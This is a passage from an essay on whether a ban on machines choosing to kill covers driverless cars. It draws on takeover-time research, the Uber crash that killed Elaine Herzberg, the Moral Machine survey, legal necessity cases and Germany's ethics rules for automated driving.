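The test doesn't excuse everything a car might do. Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail on a slope above a cliff, and it steers into an occupied car to stop itself. It can stop only because the other car is in the way, so it uses the people inside as a barrier, even though stopping doesn't require their deaths. Many people who accept the doctrine would object to that more than to the swerve.

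A car presumably intends nothing, so the intentions that matter are those of the people who designed it. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) argues that a startled driver who swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family would probably not be prosecuted for that alone, because a split-second reaction involves no forethought or malice. He holds programmers and manufacturers to a higher standard because they make potentially life-and-death decisions without that urgency. In an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives*, he says that a choice programmed in advance is a deliberate decision because it involves forethought.

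Lin is right that the programmers' decision is deliberate, but a deliberate decision need not aim at anyone's death. Officials who raise a speed limit may know that more people will die as a result, and still not want anyone to die. Unlike a driver, though, the programmers cannot say they had no time to think, so they have to be able to defend the rule they wrote.

### Targets and bystanders

Unlike a weapon, which searches for people to attack, a car searches for a way past them. Scheutz and Malle, who study what people expect of robots in moral dilemmas, accept that a car is clearly not designed to use lethal force on purpose, but point out that its physical structure still makes it capable of killing.

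A soldier in battle is a legitimate target, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement has done nothing to lose her protection. If a machine wrongs a soldier by selecting him, it is hard to see why it would wrong the pedestrian less. The comparison with weapons therefore favours cars only if what matters is that a weapon searches for its victims. A car that steers into a bystander is harder to justify than a weapon that attacks a soldier if the principle instead protects the victim's right not to be harmed.

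Lin argues that crash software makes driverless cars and weapons even more alike. In *This week the UN is going to debate the ethics of killer robots*, Steadman (2014) quotes Lin's remark that programming a car to hit one kind of object over another "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm". In a later chapter, Lin reasons that a car that puts its own occupants first should hit the lightest thing available, such as a child or a Mini Cooper. A car that puts other people first should hit a sturdy Volvo rather than a Ford Pinto, which he describes as prone to exploding on impact.

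Lin's best example has two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. If the car must hit one, minimising harm means hitting the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Riders would then be more likely to be hit because they took the care to wear a helmet, and Lin suggests that some might stop.

The software in Lin's examples resembles an autonomous weapon in that it sorts people by features its sensors can detect and directs harm towards one group. But the car would hit the rider with the helmet because he will probably live, whereas a weapon selects someone in order to kill him. The car that protects only its occupants is closer to a weapon, since it steers towards whoever is lightest and so likely to be hurt most. Even then, its occupants would be at least as safe if the child got out of the way, so the examples don't show that a car aims to kill the people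 it selects.

### Does the car decide anything?

One might reply that a car cannot break the principle because it doesn't choose anything. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) responds to a survey on whom cars should spare, and accuses its researchers of making reckless assumptions about the cars' ability to make decisions. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* argues that cars have no moral agency and that the word "autonomous" is misleading.

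Purves and colleagues consider a blunter version of this thought, that asking what a driverless car should do may be as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. They suggest it may be more precise to ask which movement of the car would lead to a better outcome, or what its programmers should have designed it to do. They still use the ordinary way of speaking because it is simpler and they think it is coherent.

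If this reasoning shows that cars don't decide, it shows the same about weapons. A weapon that matches sensor readings to a description of an enemy soldier is also only running a program. A principle against machines choosing to kill would then forbid something that no machine does, so it would rule out neither weapons nor cars.

A driverless car also differs from an avalanche in that it selects, in a sense, whom it hits. Its path depends on its estimates of where people are and, in some designs, how badly each would be hurt, whereas an avalanche takes the same course whoever is below. Selection in this sense requires neither understanding nor moral agency. Purves and his co-authors rely on something similar when they say that their improved landmine would choose whom to kill.

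### Four versions of the principle

Whether the principle covers cars depends on its wording. The table applies four versions of it to six cases. The car that brakes too late hits someone who was already in its path. The car that swerves leaves its lane to avoid several people and will probably kill one person on the pavement. The autonomous weapon attacks people, not missiles.

| Case | No machine built to kill | No machine that selects which person dies | No machine act foreseen to kill unless a human decides then | No machine that imposes a risk of death |
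|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Airbag | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on "foreseen" | Forbidden |
| Automatic emergency braking | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on "foreseen" | Forbidden |
| Car that brakes too late | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on "foreseen" | Forbidden |
| Car that swerves into a bystander | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
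| Autonomous weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The ban on imposing any risk of death forbids far too much. It would rule out all driving, whether by humans or computers, along with trains, lifts and devices that save many more people than they kill.

The ban on acts foreseen to kill can be read broadly or narrowly. Read broadly, it covers any device that manufacturers can foresee will kill someone, even if only a few among millions do. This version also forbids far too much, because airbags have killed some people, particularly children in front seats, and a car that brakes hard may cause a lorry to run into the back of it. Read narrowly, the ban covers only acts likely to cause a death in the particular case. This allows airbags and emergency braking. It also allows the car that brakes too late, because the braking makes the death less likely. It still forbids the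 swerve unless a human approves it at the time. The narrow reading is close to Asaro's demand for an informed human decision in every case, although he was writing about the deliberate use of force.

A ban on machines that select which person dies comes closest to the Pope's sentence. It allows landmines, which most campaigners would not want, and among the cars it forbids only the one that swerves. A manufacturer could comply by having its cars brake in their lane and never steer into anyone, but more people could die as a result. Lin imagines a car that will kill both a girl and a grandmother if it goes straight on, but only one of them if it swerves. In another version of his case, 10 or 100 people are in the way, and a car that obeyed the ban would have to hit them all.

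This version also becomes much broader if selecting who bears a slightly higher risk counts as selecting who dies. It would then cover every decision about how much room to leave a cyclist.

The ban on machines built to kill does not cover any car in the table. But read literally, it also forbids rifles, even though a human aims and fires them, so it would disarm every army. Nor does it make an exception for careful use. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots as “Evil Means”?*, notes that armies can use mines to defend fixed installations, in marked areas fenced off from civilians. This version also does not mention decisions, which were what most worried the campaigners.

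A combined principle works better: no machine built to kill may attack a person unless a human decides on that attack. This forbids landmines and autonomous weapons but allows rifles and the four devices and cars that are not weapons. Exempting cars this way is not arbitrary if intending a death is worse than foreseeing one. Someone who rejects that distinction will find it hard to explain why the swerving car is exempt, since its software selected the person it killed.

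Even if this principle does not cover the swerve, other moral rules may forbid it. The bystander was in no danger until the car turned towards her, and many people think it wrong for a human driver to save several people by steering into someone who was safe.

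## Could a human take the decision in the moment?

Asaro wants a human to make an informed decision before a machine kills anyone. With a driverless car, someone in the car or at a remote screen would have to approve a dangerous manoeuvre while the car could still carry it out. Whether this is possible depends mainly on how far the car travels while the person is deciding.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. On a dry road it might brake at 8 m/s². The distance it needs once the brakes are on is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

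13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 12 metres

If software starts braking 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian appears, the car stops after about 16 metres. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car travels 21 of the 25 metres before it begins to slow, and it hits her at about 40 km/h. If the person takes 5 seconds, the car doesn't brake at all before it hits her, because it reaches her after 1.8 seconds. To stop in time, the car has to start braking within about 0.9 seconds.

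### How long people take to respond

These delays are assumptions, but researchers have measured similar ones in studies of Level 3 driving, where the car alerts the driver to take over. Takeover time is the interval between the alert and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues (2019), in which the average across studies was 2.72 seconds and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

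People were quicker in real cars. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, and each manufacturer's average takeover time fell between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from the same data. Many of these drivers were probably test staff who were already watching the road, so their times may be a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been reading would take over.

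Response time also depends on conditions. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to respond to an urgent alarm in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds. Li and colleagues (2018) gave drivers something to read and a less urgent reason to take over. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average and older drivers took 4.33 seconds.

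The table applies some of these averages to the pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

| Measured average | Delay | Distance covered in that time at 50 km/h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest study in Zhang's analysis | 0.69 s | 10 m | Stops after 22 m |
| Manufacturers' cars | 1.14 s | 16 m | Hits her at about 24 km/h |
| Fastest of 28 conditions listed by Liang and colleagues | 1.88 s | 26 m | Hits her before braking |
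| Average across studies | 2.72 s | 38 m | Hits her before braking |
| Slowest of the 28 conditions (older drivers, reading) | 4.33 s | 60 m | Hits her before braking |

So some people in some conditions would respond in time, but most would not. Liang and colleagues note that there is usually a sizeable minority of drivers who need much longer than average to take over. Takeover times are also measured from the alert, so they exclude any time the car needs to detect the pedestrian.

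A driver can also take over quickly but badly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that much of this research relies on simulators. It also points out that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understood the situation. This is one reason researchers recommend giving drivers much more warning than the takeover time alone. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds. Experimenters often use seven seconds, though Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given that much warning still understood the situation poorly.

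At 50 km/h a car covers 97 metres in seven seconds. A car that detects a pedestrian 97 metres ahead can stop within 12 metres, so it hardly needs a human's help to avoid her. A warning long enough for a person to make an informed decision is usually also long enough for the car to avoid the emergency by itself.

An approver only has to press a button but, like a driver taking over a car, must first work out what is happening and what to do. Otherwise, the approval would be the rubber stamp that Human Rights Watch warned about. Working this out probably also accounts for much of the variation in how long takeovers take, because getting physically ready seems to vary less. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to do so, for instance by putting their hands back on the wheel, changed little between situations.

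If the approver is remote, the video also takes time to arrive and the answer takes time to get back. If the two delays add up to 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 2.8 metres, and with the person who responded in 1.5 seconds, the impact is now at 47 km/h instead of 40. The extra delay would do no harm if the car still had room to stop.

Asaro's rule matters more for a swerve towards a bystander than for braking. Suppose the pedestrian steps out only 12 metres ahead. Even with the software's 0.3-second delay, the car cannot stop, and it hits her at about 30 km/h roughly one second after she appears. A human would have less than a second to notice the man on the pavement, compare his danger with hers and approve the swerve. Requiring human approval would therefore in practice forbid nearly all such swerves. There may be exceptions, such as when a lorry's brakes fail at the top of a long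 hill.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Takeover studies mostly measure how people respond to an alarm. A human on the loop may not get one, because software often gives no warning when it misreads the road. The person then has to watch the whole time and notice the mistake unaided.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers usually left abnormal conditions to the operator, who had little to do for most of a shift and then suddenly had to act on very little information. By contrast, people who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

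She also drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary that applies her argument to self-driving cars, quotes her conclusion that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She therefore thought it humanly impossible to keep watch for unlikely faults.

Improving the software would probably make safety drivers worse at their job, because they would wait longer between interventions. If a car needed its safety driver to intervene once every 10,000 hours, to use an invented figure, someone watching it full time would wait about five years to be needed.

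### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, which had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, a trained operator, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

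NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
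| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

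The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect such pedestrians.

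The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator could also take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

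Uber left hard braking to the human for that one second, and the system didn't alert her that the second had begun. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph, rather than 39, if it had braked steadily at 7 m/s² from the start of that second.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

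Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. Her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers gave a different account at her sentencing. They said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

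An attentive driver could probably have prevented the collision. Herzberg would have entered the driver's normal field of view no later than 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend, and the NTSB calculated that a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond. Her death is therefore much better evidence for Bainbridge's point about attention than for the claim that humans react too slowly to help.

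The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than it needs. Researchers have found this tendency in settings such as air traffic control and aviation crashes, and operators tend to miss more failures when failures are rare. A single case can't show how much of Vasquez's behaviour was complacency and how much was a decision to watch television at work. But other operators also broke Uber's phone rules. Uber's occasional checks of the in-car video caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine. It had apparently never checked Vasquez's video before the crash.

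Uber had also made the job harder. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both tasks to a single operator with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the operator and removed a safeguard.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

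Only Vasquez faced criminal charges over the death. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, Sheila Polk. Polk (2019) concluded in a one-page letter, without explanation, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", and sent the case back. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

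In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether she, or anyone else in her position, could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor, quoted by NHPR, said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

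The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of outcome, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She argued that the nearest human operator may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, explains the idea as protecting the technological system at the operator's expense.

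Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had more control than the term suggests, with a steering wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, and Uber's rules forbade her to use a phone. But Uber had built a system that depended on her attention, even though decades of research suggested that her attention would fail. People can hold her responsible for not watching and still recognise Uber's part, which the criminal case left out. How to divide the blame fairly is a larger question that depends on what blame requires.

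A human in the loop could be in a much worse position than Vasquez. If the law required a remote employee to approve every swerve that might kill someone, she would have less than a second, a delayed picture and no practical way to judge the manoeuvre. The record would still show that she had approved it, so she could be blamed for a decision over which she had little control.

### Decisions that can wait

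Not every life-and-death decision has to be made in the last second, and this is the best reply in favour of keeping humans in the loop. A car that has stopped at a flooded road can wait while a person decides whether it should continue, and remote staff already advise driverless cars in some situations. People can take hours or days to decide whether a whole fleet should keep running.

People did take such decisions after Herzberg's death. Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend the company's permission to test there. When Uber resumed in December, it put two people in each car again. When the NTSB published its report, Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber had also changed the software to keep track of an object's earlier positions and to brake hard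 even when braking could only soften a collision. In a simulation by Uber, the new software detected Herzberg in time and stopped the car. These choices changed who was likely to die, and the people who made them had time to gather information and think.

The reply works for these decisions, but it doesn't meet Asaro's demand. Officials who let a fleet go back on the road accept some risk to the public, but they don't consider the particular pedestrian whom a car may later hit. If the principle requires a human to judge each killing, a human decision to stop or restart the service cannot satisfy it.

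Having time also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Uber could take as long as it liked to decide whether to remove the second operator and disable Volvo's emergency braking, and the NTSB found that both changes had made its testing more dangerous.

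## Can people take the decision in advance instead?

If nobody can approve a swerve in the last second before a collision, people could decide months earlier what every car should do in each type of emergency. Engineers or legislators would have time to consult experts and publish their reasons. The car would only carry out their decisions, including those about who dies.

This seems to satisfy the Pope's wording, because humans would make the choice. But the same reasoning would permit the weapons that campaigners wrote the principle to exclude. A commander who programs a drone to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley has also fixed a rule in advance, and the drone only carries it out. Asaro's version rules out advance rules for both cars and weapons, since it requires a human to consider each person before a machine kills them. So anyone who accepts such rules for cars but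 not for weapons has to rely on some other difference, such as whether a death is intended or only foreseen.

The main objection is that people who write a rule for a type of case know nothing about the particular person it will kill. Suppose the rule is to steer towards the smaller group. The people who wrote it cannot know that one day a man alone on the pavement will be trapped against a fence, while three people in the road have seen the car and are about to jump clear.

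A commission appointed by the German transport minister made a similar objection in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). In rule 8, it says that a decision between one life and another depends on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission adds that a human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but would not necessarily be culpable. Courts make that kind of judgment afterwards, when they know the facts, and programmers cannot easily turn it into a general rule for future cases.

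The objection is weaker as a reason to prefer human drivers. A driver with one second to act doesn't examine anyone's circumstances either, and the engineers at least had time to think about the type of case. But someone who holds the absolute principle can accept this and still say that the car must not swerve into anyone.

### Forty million answers

If people are to write the rule, someone must decide which people. One suggestion is to start from what the public wants. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest attempt to find out, an online game launched in June 2016 that collected 39.61 million decisions from over two million people in 233 countries and territories.

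Each player saw 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car could not save everyone, for example because its brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the player clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. The game varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

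Because many features varied at once, the team could estimate how much each one mattered, averaged over the others. Players most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for younger characters than for older ones, so players saved the younger group about three times in four. They only weakly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers, or staying on course over swerving.

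These preferences varied in strength between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries. Players from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their players chose to take part and may not represent their countries' populations. The game also showed players exactly who was in each group and who would die, information no real car would have.

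A more serious problem is that players couldn't say that a feature shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when other participants could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

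In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not the third. One could equally describe the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray reworded that option in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but most people still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

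The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each feature, where the middle meant that the feature should not count. In these answers, the preference for high-status characters disappeared, but the preference for the young remained strong. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it, though the result was similar among those who had moved the slider in question. So people seem to reject discrimination by status once they can say so, but what they want for children depends on how researchers ask.

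### Preferences and permission

John Harris, whose *The Immoral Machine* is a response to this experiment, would not be satisfied by a better survey. He sets out what he takes to be the team's argument in four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Use the result to claim popular acceptance, and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars are programmed with the best solutions.
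3. Treat the public's agreement as a moral licence.
4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or condemn people outside them in order to preserve the car and its occupants.

Harris thinks the argument fails at every step. His main complaint is that preferences are not moral judgments. A player can click on the executive instead of the homeless man for a bad reason or for none, but a moral judgment needs reasons that other people can examine. Harris also objects that the victims get no due process, since nobody hears their case before the car kills them.

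Awad and colleagues had partly answered the first complaint in their original paper. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. They collected preferences because, they argued, even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work would be useless if the public disagreed and refused to use the cars. Germany's commission, for example, wanted to ban any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that did this would have to explain itself when a car killed children to spare adults.

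That claim is more modest than the licence in Harris's third step. But the paper's closing pages also describe as welcome the chance to make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has decided what it believes to be right. Harris therefore had some reason for his reading, even if he overstated the paper's argument.

The reply doesn't address due process, because no survey gives a hearing to the person the car eventually hits. But nobody gets a hearing before a human driver hits them either, so Harris can't be asking for one in the last second before a crash. His objection makes more sense as a limit on what people may authorise beforehand, namely that they should not write rules that select victims if they cannot give those victims a hearing first.

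*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a paper based on Kant's philosophy of law, also argues that popular preferences are largely irrelevant, but it reaches a different conclusion about deciding in advance. If a car must kill either one person or five, its makers seem to have both a legal duty not to kill the one and a legal duty not to kill the five. Enforcing contradictory duties would be arbitrary, so justice requires the law to revise them until the case has an answer. The paper questions whether that answer is obviously to kill the one, because justice does not normally let anyone violate one person's rights to benefit many.

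### Killing from necessity

English judges have considered whether people may kill an innocent person to save others. In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving four men in a small boat with almost no food or water. After nearly three weeks, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed Richard Parker, the 17-year-old cabin boy, who was already ill, and the three survivors ate him. A ship rescued them a few days later. In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the judges held that necessity was no defence to murder and sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

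Harris uses this case against anyone who would program a car to kill people outside it in order to save those inside. The comparison is imperfect, because Dudley and Stephens needed Parker dead, whereas swerving onto the pavement can save a car's passengers even if nobody there dies. Murder in English law also requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. A jury may infer that intention if the defendant knew that death was virtually certain, but it is unclear how this would apply to an engineer who knew that a rule would kill somebody, somewhere, in the next ten years.

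The exception came in 2000, when the Court of Appeal considered the conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary. Mary depended on Jodie's heart and lungs to stay alive, and the strain would probably have killed both twins within months. Separating them could save Jodie but would kill Mary. The court allowed the operation. According to a note in *The Immoral Machine*, the court recognised necessity as a defence to what would otherwise have been an unlawful killing, but said that its judgment applied only to this case.

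The twins' case gives little support to a rule written in advance. Several teams of doctors, including experts the court called in from other hospitals, examined the girls and agreed on the medical facts. The judges then considered what would happen to these two children and refused to make their answer a rule for others. Although Mary died, she received something close to the due process that Harris says crash software lacks.

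### The German rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in deciding what the state may authorise in advance. Its parliament passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after an armed man threatened to crash a stolen light aircraft into a Frankfurt skyscraper in 2003. The act let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them.

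The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared this provision void. The judges held that parliament lacked the power to enact it and that, where innocent people were on board, it violated their right to life and their dignity. The state would be treating the passengers as mere objects by killing them to save others. The judges held that this was so even if the passengers had only minutes to live, because the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains. They dismissed as a "preposterous fiction" the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane.

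Uncertainty also counted against the law. A pilots' association told the court that fighter crews can see little of what is happening inside another aircraft, so the minister would often have to guess what the hijackers meant to do. Passengers might also overpower them at the last moment. The court did allow the state to shoot down a plane carrying only attackers, since they were responsible for the danger and could end it by turning away.

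The judges expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot down an airliner anyway, so the law could still excuse a person who acted in a desperate situation. They decided only that parliament could not declare such killings lawful in advance. The ruling is close to the opposite of the proposal to let people fix the rule beforehand.

The Ethics Commission, whose chairman was a former judge of the Constitutional Court, applied this reasoning to cars in its rule 9. In an unavoidable accident, the car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Commission member Christoph Lütge gives human dignity as the reason a car may not choose between a child and an older person. The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and people who create the risks of traffic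 must not sacrifice those who are not involved. However, under the same rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which came into force in July 2021, put part of this into law. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The Act doesn't expressly say whether the system may consider how many lives are at risk.

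### Fewer injuries without trading lives?

Rule 9 seems to forbid weighing lives and then to permit it. The commission defends this by saying that programmers do not know who the victims will be. If a rule reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest while the victims are unknown, including the interest of those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand.

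The defence depends on each person being equally likely to be any of the people involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred times a year a car must either hit five people in its lane or swerve into one person on the pavement, and that everyone it hits dies. If cars stay in their lane, 500 people die a year, and if they swerve, 100 do. For someone equally likely to be any of the six people, swerving cuts the chance of dying in such an emergency from five in six to one in six. But a man who always walks alone on the pavement is safe in these emergencies if cars stay in their lane and dies if they swerve, so he has no reason to agree to swerving.

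The commission doesn't accept the swerve either. It refuses to infer from its own argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it calls any killing by an autonomous vehicle a wrong. To explain why manufacturers would not be liable for every such wrong, it compares crash software with an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent this. The comparison works for a car that fails to brake in time, but not for one that swerves into a pedestrian because its makers programmed it to, since the software is then working as intended.

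The two parts of rule 9 are consistent if they apply to different acts. Programmers may reduce injuries without sacrificing anyone by making cars slow down earlier, brake harder and keep away from people. They may not make a car turn towards someone who was safe. Cases in which everyone is already in danger fall between these two, such as when a skidding car will hit either three people or one person next to them. The commission thought it might be reasonable to require the car to take the course that kills the fewest people in such cases, but its members could not agree and recommended further study.

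### One collision, five policies

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car with one occupant is on a narrow street when three people step out in front of it, too close for it to stop. There is a wall on one side of the street and one person on the pavement on the other side. The car can brake in its lane, brake and swerve onto the pavement, or brake and steer into the wall. The probabilities of death below are invented.

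| Manoeuvre | Each of the three people in the road | Person on the pavement | Occupant | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Swerve onto pavement | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Steer into wall | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.7 |

Of the five policies, always braking in lane leads to the most expected deaths, but it is also the only one that clearly complies with the absolute principle. The car doesn't choose to kill anyone, since braking only makes deaths in its path less likely. The German commission's rules probably also require braking, because the person on the pavement is not involved and the commission refuses to make occupants sacrifice themselves for others. In this example, keeping to the principle means 0.6 more expected deaths than the best alternative.

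Minimising expected harm sends the car onto the pavement, where it endangers someone who was safe. This is the clearest breach of the principle among the five, because the software compares the people the car could hit and steers towards one of them.

Harris proposes "Oates Law", under which a car must never kill other people to spare its occupants. It is named after Captain Lawrence Oates, who walked out of his tent into a blizzard on Scott's Antarctic expedition in 1912, hoping his companions would survive without him. Here the law would send the car into the wall. There is a good case for it, because the occupants chose to travel by car and the pedestrians get no benefit from their journey. But Oates decided for himself, and a car that drives an unwilling passenger into a wall kills someone who would otherwise have lived. Oates Law therefore breaks the absolute principle unless the passenger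 agreed to it.

Jason Millar would let the passenger decide. In *An ethical dilemma* (2014), published by Robohub, he imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Millar compares the passenger to a patient near the end of life. Doctors may not impose treatment on patients who refuse it, even when they are sure it would be best, and he argues that designers have no more right to settle such a personal question for the people in their cars. He accepts that nobody can ask passengers about every possible crash, and would ask them only about the serious choices.

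The medical comparison supports only half of Millar's proposal. A patient who refuses resuscitation decides about her own life, and so does a passenger who tells the car to steer into the wall. This comes close to what Asaro wants, because a human has made an informed decision about the particular person who will die. But a passenger who tells the car to protect him at all costs is deciding about the child's life, and no doctor would let one patient make that decision for another. In the street with the wall, his instruction would let the car stay in its lane or mount the pavement. If it mounts the pavement, it selects a victim whom no human has considered, despite the passenger's earlier instruction.

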